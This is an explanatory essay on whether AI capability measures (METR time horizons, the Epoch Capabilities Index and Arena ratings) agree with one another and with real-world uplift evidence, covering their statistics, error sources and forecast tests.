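# Checking open-ended measures of AI capability against one another and against evidence from real use

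## The measures, and the field evidence they are checked against

People who track AI progress need to compare models released months or years apart, and they mostly rely on test results to do so. In early 2025, test results and a study of real work seemed to conflict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the length of software task the best models could finish had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR, the Berkeley research nonprofit behind that paper, also ran a randomized trial, which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

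Both findings can be true, because the test scored AI working alone on self-contained tasks, while the trial timed programmers who had AI to help them.

### Why ordinary tests run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores can't exceed 100%, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release, meaning that the best models score near the top. The scores then no longer show which of those models is better. For example, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. The same problem occurs when a benchmark is too hard for the models being compared. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

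The post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off for test designers. If they write all the questions at about one difficulty, the test separates models near that level very finely but hardly separates any others. If they spread the questions out, each level has only a few and the results get noisy. Designers also often pick tasks because current models fail them, as Kwa and colleagues point out, so scores on a new benchmark tend to start near zero, climb fast and then flatten because of the test rather than the models.

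Ceiling-free measures, which have no maximum score, are an attempt to get around this. Three families are in wide use, and all of them are based on the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. In each family, x is a model's strength minus the difficulty of what it is tested against, which may be a long task, a hard benchmark or another model. The probability can't exceed 100%, but the measured strength can keep rising as long as there are hard enough tests.

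### Time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent should complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. (An agent is a model plus software that lets it run commands and work through many steps.) METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An expert's estimate stands in where no usable timing exists, which is the case for 29% of the tasks according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Agents then attempt every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each agent METR fits the curve

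P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the task's length, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates from the agent's passes and fails. When t equals h the difference is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

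p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%. Those two figures imply a slope, β, of about 1, so the curve predicts a success rate of roughly 20% on four-hour tasks. The doubling time is how long it takes the horizon of the best models to double.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed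 results on the rest.

The measure also leaves out much of working life. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little background in the project. METR (2026) adds that no task involves going back and forth with a person, that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, and that some jobs aren't worth delegating below 98% reliability. A horizon also doesn't convert directly into time saved. To estimate time saved, someone would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it.

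Although the scale has no upper limit, any particular set of tasks does. METR's suite of about 230 tasks contained nothing longer than 30 hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. The update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Whether the measure remains "ceiling-free" therefore depends partly on METR continuing to build harder tests.

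### Composite index

A composite index gives each model a single score, estimated from many benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. The main public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in it. Hardly any model has taken all of them, so the method relies on overlap. If one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C, then B links the two models and also shows how hard A is compared with C. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

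score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together from the table of results. Release dates play no part in the fit, so a trend over time isn't something the method assumes.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML has a shallow slope of 0.08, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, and a model at 140 should score 39%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same models should score 72% and 25%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A ten-point gain in raw score can therefore represent quite different amounts of progress on different benchmarks, and the ECI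 is largely meant to correct for this.

Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and rescales tests with known faulty questions so that the best attainable score counts as 100% (*Included benchmarks*). If a model has several settings, such as more or less time to think, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark.

The formula does not fix where the scale starts or how big a point is. For example, adding 50 to every C and every D would not change any prediction. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models' scores have meaning. This makes the ECI harder to interpret than a time horizon, though both Epoch AI and Ho's team have offered rough conversions from one to the other. Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as the same kind of model as the ECI, borrowed from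 educational testing, with human working time tied to the difficulty scale.

The ECI also assumes that one number can capture a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that, because the index relies on a broad set of benchmarks, a specialist model can get a low score while being very good in its own field, and a developer can push a model's score above its real ability by tuning it for popular benchmarks. The ECI does not measure whether anyone gets useful work out of a model.

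### Pairwise rating

A pairwise rating comes from asking judges which of two models' outputs they prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a public website where a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. This method needs no answer key, so the questions can get harder as the models improve.

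Simply counting wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical method for ranking players, deals with this by giving every model a strength ξ and setting

P(A beats B) = σ(ξ_A − ξ_B)

Most leaderboards stretch these strengths onto the Elo scale familiar from chess, where the same relationship reads

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

*GenAI Arena* (2024) calculates that a model rated 1,200 would win about 64% of comparisons against one rated 1,100. A 200-point lead means winning about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. These percentages depend only on the gap between the ratings, so the zero point is again arbitrary. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) notes that Chatbot Arena anchored its scale by fixing one open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

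Votes record which answer visitors prefer, so when visitors can't tell a right answer from a confident wrong one, the rating doesn't reflect the difference. Ratings are also relative. If every model on the site improved by the same amount, the gaps between their ratings would not change. Ratings can show progress over the years only because new models are compared with old ones, directly or through a chain of opponents.

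In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, and argue that this can break the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. They also found that a few companies could test many private versions and publish only the best result. Meta tried 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the versions were equally good, luck would inflate the best score. Some of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, but that doesn't explain the counts.

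### Evidence from real work and real use

Field evidence comes from real work or real use of AI rather than from test scores. Much of it concerns uplift, the change that access to AI causes in a person's or team's output or speed. The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, so that any other difference between the groups is due to chance. Trials are slow, so newer models are often out by the time the results appear.

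A natural experiment uses an outside event in place of random assignment. If a government blocks a chatbot or a service goes down, some people lose access for reasons unrelated to how good they are at their jobs. Output records are data produced in the course of work, such as counts of pull requests (proposed code changes that someone must accept, or merge, before they become part of a project). They can cover very large numbers of people, but those who take up AI early may have been more productive to begin with.

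Surveys collect people's estimates of how much AI helps them. They can cover work that leaves no record, but their accuracy depends on how well people judge their own speed. AI companies have detailed data on how their staff use the companies' own models, but outsiders can rarely check it in full. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusual access, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Usage and revenue figures show how many people use AI and what they pay for it. Both depend on price, marketing and habit as well as the models' capability.

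### Checking a measure

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with intelligence tests, and two of their terms are useful here. A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same thing, as when two thermometers of different makes give the same reading. It has criterion validity when it predicts an outcome people care about outside the test, as when high scorers on an entrance exam go on to get good grades. Comparing time horizons with ECI scores checks convergent validity, while comparing either of them with field evidence checks criterion validity. Most of the studies use uplift as the outcome.

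Researchers usually report agreement as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. At 1, two quantities rise together along a perfect straight line; at 0, they have no straight-line relationship; at −1, one falls along a perfect straight line as the other rises. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line accounts for, and with a single predictor it equals the correlation squared. Across their tasks, Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of −0.91 between the logarithm of human working time and the models' average success rate, meaning that models tended to do worse on longer tasks. The R² is therefore 0.83, so task length accounts for 83% of the variation in success and other features of the tasks account for the rest.

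A confidence interval is a range showing how far an estimate might move by chance, depending on the sample. METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated this interval by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from its own suite and recalculating the horizon for each set. About 2.5% of the results fell below the interval and 2.5% above it. Epoch AI reports a 90% credible interval, a Bayesian range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the assumptions.

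A narrow interval does not prove that a score is valid. *Arena-Rank*, from LMArena, the company that now runs the Arena leaderboard, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124, plus or minus about six points. The interval is narrow because many people voted, and it doesn't show whether they preferred the better answers.

A measure's level is its value on one date, and its growth rate is how fast that value changes. The growth rate can be right even when the level is wrong. If every time horizon were ten times too long, for example, the doubling time would still be correct. Sampling luck also distorts the trend less than the level, because an unusually hard batch of tasks lowers every model's horizon at once. Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any single model's horizon for this reason.

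Growth rates, unlike rankings, need a unit that stays the same size along the whole scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no AI measure has one. Nobody has shown that one more point or one more doubling always means the same increase in capability, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain on its own index should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian's evidence supports Lewis. They estimated directly from the results how hard each METR task was for AI, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two jumps are the same size on METR's chart.

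## What agreement between two trend measures can prove

Time horizons, ECI scores and pairwise ratings have all gone up over the past few years. That alone is weak evidence that they measure the same thing, because almost any two things that rise over the same period will seem to agree. Two measures can agree in at least five ways. Here they are, roughly from the easiest to achieve by accident to the hardest:

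1. Both put the models in the same order.
2. One fixed rule converts scores on one scale into scores on the other, for older and newer models alike.
3. Both grow at the same rate once they are in the same units.
4. Both speed up or slow down at the same date.
5. One of them correctly predicts the other's result for a new model before anyone has measured it.

### Why rising series correlate

In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule compared the share of marriages in England and Wales that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95. Neither affected the other; both fell over the same decades. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that even a straight line, a parabola and an exponential curve will all appear correlated over a short enough period. For example, t and t² have a correlation of 0.97 when t runs from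 0 to 1.

More data doesn't necessarily help. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) examines unrelated series in which each random step starts where the last one ended, using a statistic that can also detect curved relationships. As the series get longer, the statistic doesn't shrink to zero but ends up at a random value that could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Switching from scores to rankings doesn't avoid the problem, which *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) examines for rankings.

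Two measures can easily rank models in the same order. Any sensible measure will put GPT-2 below GPT-4 and GPT-4 below GPT-5, but so would a list of release dates. Agreement is more informative when the models came out within a few months of each other, because their release dates are a poor guide to which is more capable.

Date adjustment does this for the whole data set. The analyst removes the part of each score that the release date predicts, then checks whether models that are unusually good for their date on one measure are also unusually good on the other. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) recommends a version of this remedy, adding the time trend to the regression as a separate variable. The correlations between benchmarks that Epoch AI reports, discussed later under factor analysis, need the same adjustment.

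But most of the difference between a 2022 model and a 2026 model is real progress, and the adjustment removes it along with the coincidental agreement. Measurement noise can hide the small differences that remain, so a weak correlation after adjustment may mean only that the scores are noisy.

### When the conversion builds in the answer

ECI points and doublings of the time horizon are different units, so nobody can compare their growth rates without a conversion. The obvious way to get one is to take the models that have both scores and fit a line:

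log₂ h = a + bC

Here h is the time horizon, C is the ECI score, and b is the number of doublings per ECI point. But b depends on how fast the two measures happened to grow.

Suppose, for example, that the ECI rises by 15 points a year while the horizon doubles three times a year. The fitted b will be about 3/15, or 0.2 doublings per point. Converting the ECI's growth into doublings then gives 15 × 0.2 = 3 a year, which matches the horizon perfectly. But if the horizon had doubled only once a year, b would have been about 1/15 and the match would have been just as perfect. Because the two would have matched whatever the data looked like, their agreement isn't evidence of anything.

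One way around this is to fit the conversion on models released before some date, then test it unchanged on later ones. Another is to calibrate on tasks instead of on models over time. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from model performance, then ties that difficulty scale to human working times. This kind of calibration doesn't build in a growth rate, although any errors in the human times carry over.

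A change of pace is harder to get for free. A straight-line conversion can make two overall slopes match, but it can't put a bend in one series where the other has none. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* makes the general point that a high correlation between two complicated series is much stronger evidence than the same correlation between two simple ones. A steady trend is about as simple as a series can be. The advantage disappears if the analyst lets the conversion curve freely, because the curve can then absorb the bend. (The tests for such a change have their own section.)

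### Errors that leave the growth rate alone, and errors that don't

Two time horizons measured on different tasks are in the same unit, so their growth rates can be compared directly. The comparison relies on how long the tasks take humans, and those times can be badly wrong. Whether the errors affect the trend depends on what kind they are.

Start with an error of constant size. Suppose every task really takes people k times as long as METR recorded. The success curve depends only on log h − log t, so adding log k to both terms leaves every predicted success rate as it was. The corrected horizon, h′, is therefore kh. If the horizon doubles every T months, then after m months

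log₂ h = a + m/T

and the corrected version is

log₂ h′ = (a + log₂ k) + m/T

The whole line moves up or down by log₂ k. Its slope is still 1/T, so the doubling time doesn't change.

Factors of this kind can be large. When Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AI agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. If the ratio were always ten, measuring in maintainers' time would make every horizon ten times shorter. With a four-month doubling time, models would reach any given horizon about 13 months later than the chart shows, but they would be improving just as fast. Changing the required success rate has a similar effect. In the same study, horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than for 50%, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons.

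Now suppose the recorded times are about right for short tasks but increasingly too long for hard ones. A simple way to write this is h′ = h^γ, with h in minutes and γ below 1. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ h′ = γ log₂ h = γa + (γ/T)m

so the slope is now γ/T and the doubling time is T/γ. With γ = 0.8, a 10-minute horizon becomes 6.3 minutes, while a 1,000-minute horizon (nearly 17 hours) becomes 251 minutes (just over 4). A doubling time of 4 months becomes 5. If γ is above 1, the correction goes the other way and progress is faster than it looked.

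Kwa and colleagues seem to have encountered a real case when they recalculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues for which annotators guessed the human times. The horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. One likely reason is that the annotators underestimated how long contractors need for the easiest issues, which makes the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. If this explained the whole gap, the correction would need a γ of about 0.5 (70/143), but the tasks also differed in other ways.

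Choosing a different definition can have the same effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data but defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This version doubles every 1.9 months, against 6.8 for the usual one over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the new horizon is the point where two falling curves cross. If the slopes stay fixed, at β_A for the AI and β_H for people, the crossing point grows in proportion to h^γ, where

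γ = β_A/(β_A − β_H)

When the two slopes are close, the denominator is small and γ is large, so a modest improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. The two doubling times imply a γ of about 3.6. Both definitions are valid, so "the growth rate of AI" has no single value even within one data set.

### How far METR's trend survives

The most direct check on the human times is ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it is based on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons and the trend, and tried several variations.

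The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every case, which is under two weeks for a four-month doubling time. The horizons themselves were less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported the same month.

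ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the trend. If they did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks (γ above 1), and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one. Checking this requires data on who did which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

Random errors can also distort the trend, because they don't affect all models equally. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. With that much noise, the tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose times were overestimated, and only the strongest models have horizons long enough for this to matter much. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how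 the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly changed the estimates for models before Opus 4.5.

METR considers this estimate very rough and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. Suppose the horizon doubled six times in two years, and a 36% reduction applied only to the last model. The total would drop to about 5.4 doublings, and the doubling time between the first and last models would rise from 4 months to about 4.5. A line fitted through many models would change less.

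The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of this. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because it had done well on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them. A few tasks can therefore move the newest point on the chart by more than half a doubling, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

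Agreement with horizons from other task sets would help if their errors differ. *weirdml time horizons* calculates horizons on a separate set of machine-learning problems, using language models' guesses of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. METR's testers were mostly experienced contractors, who could use AI on some tasks. According to the post, such differences should shift the levels more than the doubling times. But the exercise has no ground truth, as the post acknowledges, and the doubling time will be wrong if language models increasingly overestimate or underestimate the time needed as tasks get longer.

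### Equal multiples are not equal gains

So far γ has been one number for the whole scale, but the relationship between human time and difficulty can also bend partway along. One example is the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. In their October 2026 analysis, they fitted one flexible rising curve of AI difficulty against human time to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Outside the flat stretch, the curve is close to straight on a logarithmic scale.

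A small gain in ability can move a model across that stretch and multiply its horizon by ten or more. The affected models were from the GPT-4 period, and many of them had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their approach on groups of tasks they had kept out of the fit. It predicted success better than the straight-line version on all 12 scoring measures, and most of the improvement came from those mid-range models. For most individual models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

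As they acknowledge, their results don't overturn the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, choosing a starting point and unit to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. Their corrected time horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch, producing a good scale of ability but assigning the wrong number of minutes to part of it.

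Because both series come from the same passes and fails, that R² is much less impressive than it would be if they came from different tests, and it can't show whether the tasks represent real work. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the relationship should stay straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest METR tasks in that data set. Future doublings could be unusually easy or hard.

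### Predicting models that don't exist yet

A trend that fits past data well may not continue. Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. All four fit about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts were very different. Only results from new AI models can distinguish between them.

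*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours. Cotra then judged the forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

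The evidence for that revision was weaker than it looks from the headline number alone. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that included both almost no progress since the previous record and more progress than Cotra had expected in the entire year. Cotra knew this and relied partly on a simpler fact, that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated at over 8 hours.

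By November, Kinniment and colleagues were measuring horizons of up to 27 hours. That looks close to the January guess and far below the March one, but METR had switched to new, harder tasks in the meantime, so the result doesn't cleanly test either forecast. A proper test would keep the measurement the same until the forecast date.

Even a successful forecast of this kind would show only that a measure's past results predict its future ones. A test of two measures would use a new model's ECI score to predict its time horizon, and publish the prediction before METR measures it. The prediction would also need to be more accurate than one made by extending the old time-horizon trend to the model's release date, since the date alone already predicts a great deal.

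### Why one trial can't contradict a growth rate

The same distinction between levels and growth applies to METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The trial measured uplift at one date, with the models available in early 2025, and estimating a growth rate requires measurements from at least two dates. The result is consistent with AI speeding those programmers up a year later, but also with AI continuing to slow them down indefinitely.

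An uplift trial can still contradict a claim about the level, such as the claim that a model with a one-hour horizon should make a good programmer twice as fast. That claim combines the measured horizon with a rule for turning horizons into uplift, so a disappointing trial may just mean the rule is wrong. But if horizons kept doubling while similar trials on similar people kept finding the same uplift, the horizon would have failed as a predictor of uplift, however accurate its doubling time was. METR's later repeat of the developer trial, covered with the other randomized trials, matters for that reason.

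A trial can also measure change directly by comparing two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

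Nobody in the comparison worked without AI, so this design estimates how much more useful the newer model was, but not how much either model helped. The 1.8 and the time between the two release dates together give a rough growth rate for uplift, though from a small pilot on a single task.

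## Comparing time horizons, composite indices and pairwise ratings directly

Ho and colleagues, whose paper sets out the method behind the ECI, make the most direct comparison of a composite index with time horizons. They estimated capability scores for 179 models from 1,324 results on 38 benchmarks. Using a random 60% or so of the models for which METR had also published a time horizon, they fitted a straight line to predict the logarithm of the horizon from the capability score, and they kept the rest to check it. They report an R² of 0.85.

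Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Twenty of the 38 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, which was too few for a comparison. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. R² was negative for SWE-bench Verified and for LiveBench, a mixed test of reasoning, maths and coding, so guessing the average horizon for every model would have worked better. This is odd for SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, as most of METR's tasks do, and it suggests that these small comparisons are unstable.

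Six benchmarks did better than the combined score, including FrontierMath, with an R² of 0.97. But each shared at most 13 models with METR, about half as many as the combined score did. A 60/40 split of 13 models leaves about five for the check, and a line can easily pass close to five points by luck. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* names FrontierMath and METR's time horizons as cases where sparse results spread over a long period push correlations up. The combined score's result could be inflated too, since its check used only about ten models.

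### Converting capability into time

The fitted line is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score. The paper's scale is not the ECI's. It puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which the formula turns into horizons of 3.8 minutes and 181 minutes. METR's data give about 4 minutes and 137 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 2.22, should have a horizon of 37 minutes, and METR's figure is 59. The formula easily separates a four-minute model from a two-hour one, but it can be off by half or more for a particular model.

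It also converts growth rates. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by

exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6

and the doubling time is therefore

12 × ln 2 / ln 7.6 ≈ 4.1 months

The paper's main text says around 5 months, but the calculation in its footnote gives 4. The 95% interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months. This range leaves out uncertainty in the conversion factor of 3.69.

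Going the other way, METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.33 doublings a year, and

3.33 × ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.63 units a year

This is inside the interval, while the older seven-month doubling time would give 0.32, well outside it. But Ho's team used models from 2023 to November 2025, whereas METR's 3.6-month figure comes from a year later and a revised set of tasks.

The ECI gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes about 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

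### How independent the match is

The conversion was fitted to older and newer models, so it already includes METR's trend, and these doubling times don't measure that trend independently. The R² is better evidence because it could have been low. But Ho and colleagues split the models at random rather than by date, so the fit typically included models both older and newer than a held-out one. A line fitted to release dates alone would probably have predicted the held-out model's horizon fairly well too. Showing that the capability score adds information beyond release date would require comparing the two lines on the same held-out models.

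Shared test results are less of a problem. METR's horizons come from three collections of tasks (RE-Bench, HCAST and SWAA, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*), and none is among the 38 benchmarks. But both measures use similar kinds of tests. The 38 include several sets of programming, cybersecurity and computer-use tasks, and most have answers that a program can check. A company that trained its models heavily on such problems could raise both measures without making the models much better at anything else.

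Ho and colleagues looked for signs of tuning by estimating capability separately from benchmarks whose results at least one major AI company had publicized and from benchmarks that none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicized ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (the average p-value was 0.22). If real, the difference would still matter for the level of the estimated horizons, because the formula converts 0.12 units into a 56% longer horizon. The comparison also wouldn't detect training that helps on both groups of benchmarks.

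### Forecasts for new models

A harder test is to predict a new model's horizon from its index score and then wait for METR's result. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, did this in spring 2026. Anthropic's model documentation has a chart of scores on the company's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. The consultant read the scores off the chart and fitted a line relating them to the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² above 0.99. The line gave horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80% for Mythos Preview, then a new Anthropic model.

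METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.8. (The 50% horizon was above 16 hours, beyond what METR's tasks could measure reliably.) But METR tested a version from February or March, while the index score was for the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. The follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, suggests that this explains the gap, since the UK's AI Security Institute found the launch version substantially better on some cybersecurity tests. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be checked without a METR result for the launch version.

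The follow-up also shows how much a forecast can depend on which benchmarks go into the index. Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of 25 for its next chart. When the consultant refitted the line, the 80% forecast for Mythos Preview fell from 5.5 to 4.6 hours.

Epoch AI made similar forecasts in December 2025, which Mordi reported on the site AIGazine. Using a fit with an R² of 0.92, Epoch predicted time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly twice the forecast, although its very wide interval includes 2.6 hours.

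R² can be above 0.9 despite errors of this size because the horizons cover a wide range. They run from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is about six doublings, so an error of one doubling barely affects the R². But an error that large matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular model can do, or which of two new models is ahead.

### BRIDGE: human time from AI results

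*BRIDGE* compares the two kinds of measure at the level of single tasks. The researchers, most of them at the Mila institute in Montreal, collected passes and fails on METR's 170 tasks and on four other collections, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They applied a formula like the ECI's to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

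where θ is a model's ability, b is a task's difficulty and a is the task's slope. Human times play no part in this step. They enter in the next one, where the researchers used METR's tasks to fit

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The R² was 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The line can be used to estimate a human time for any task that enough models have attempted, even if no person has been timed on it.

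On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time the first human solvers took, but the R² was only 0.45, and the researchers left out every challenge that no model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates increased with the annotators' rough time bands and matched them better than guesses GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made from the task descriptions.

A model's 50% horizon is then the human time on the line where task difficulty b equals the model's ability θ. The researchers took the best model from each two-month period and found that horizons doubled about every six months.

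Calibrating on tasks makes this a better check on growth than the model-level conversion, but it isn't independent of METR, which supplied the human times and many of the passes and fails. The paper's theoretical argument for a straight line also assumes that ability and METR's horizon both grow steadily, so only the observed fit across tasks is evidence for one. And if difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks, a straight line will get some of the times in that range wrong.

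The levels agree less well than the growth rates. *BRIDGE* ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first, with a horizon of roughly two hours, less than half what METR measured. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro is three points ahead of Opus 4.5. The Mila researchers think the different mix of benchmarks probably explains the different ranking.

### Pairwise ratings as predictors of test scores

Epoch AI leaves Elo-style ratings out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Arena votes are therefore more independent of the ECI than another set of automatically marked tests would be.

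The closest published comparison is by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Using 38 models with both Arena ratings and results on six benchmarks, they tested which single number best predicted the benchmark scores of later models. One candidate was a composite index, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. They excluded the benchmark being predicted from the index to keep the test fair.

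| Predictor | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Composite index | 6.8 |
| Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

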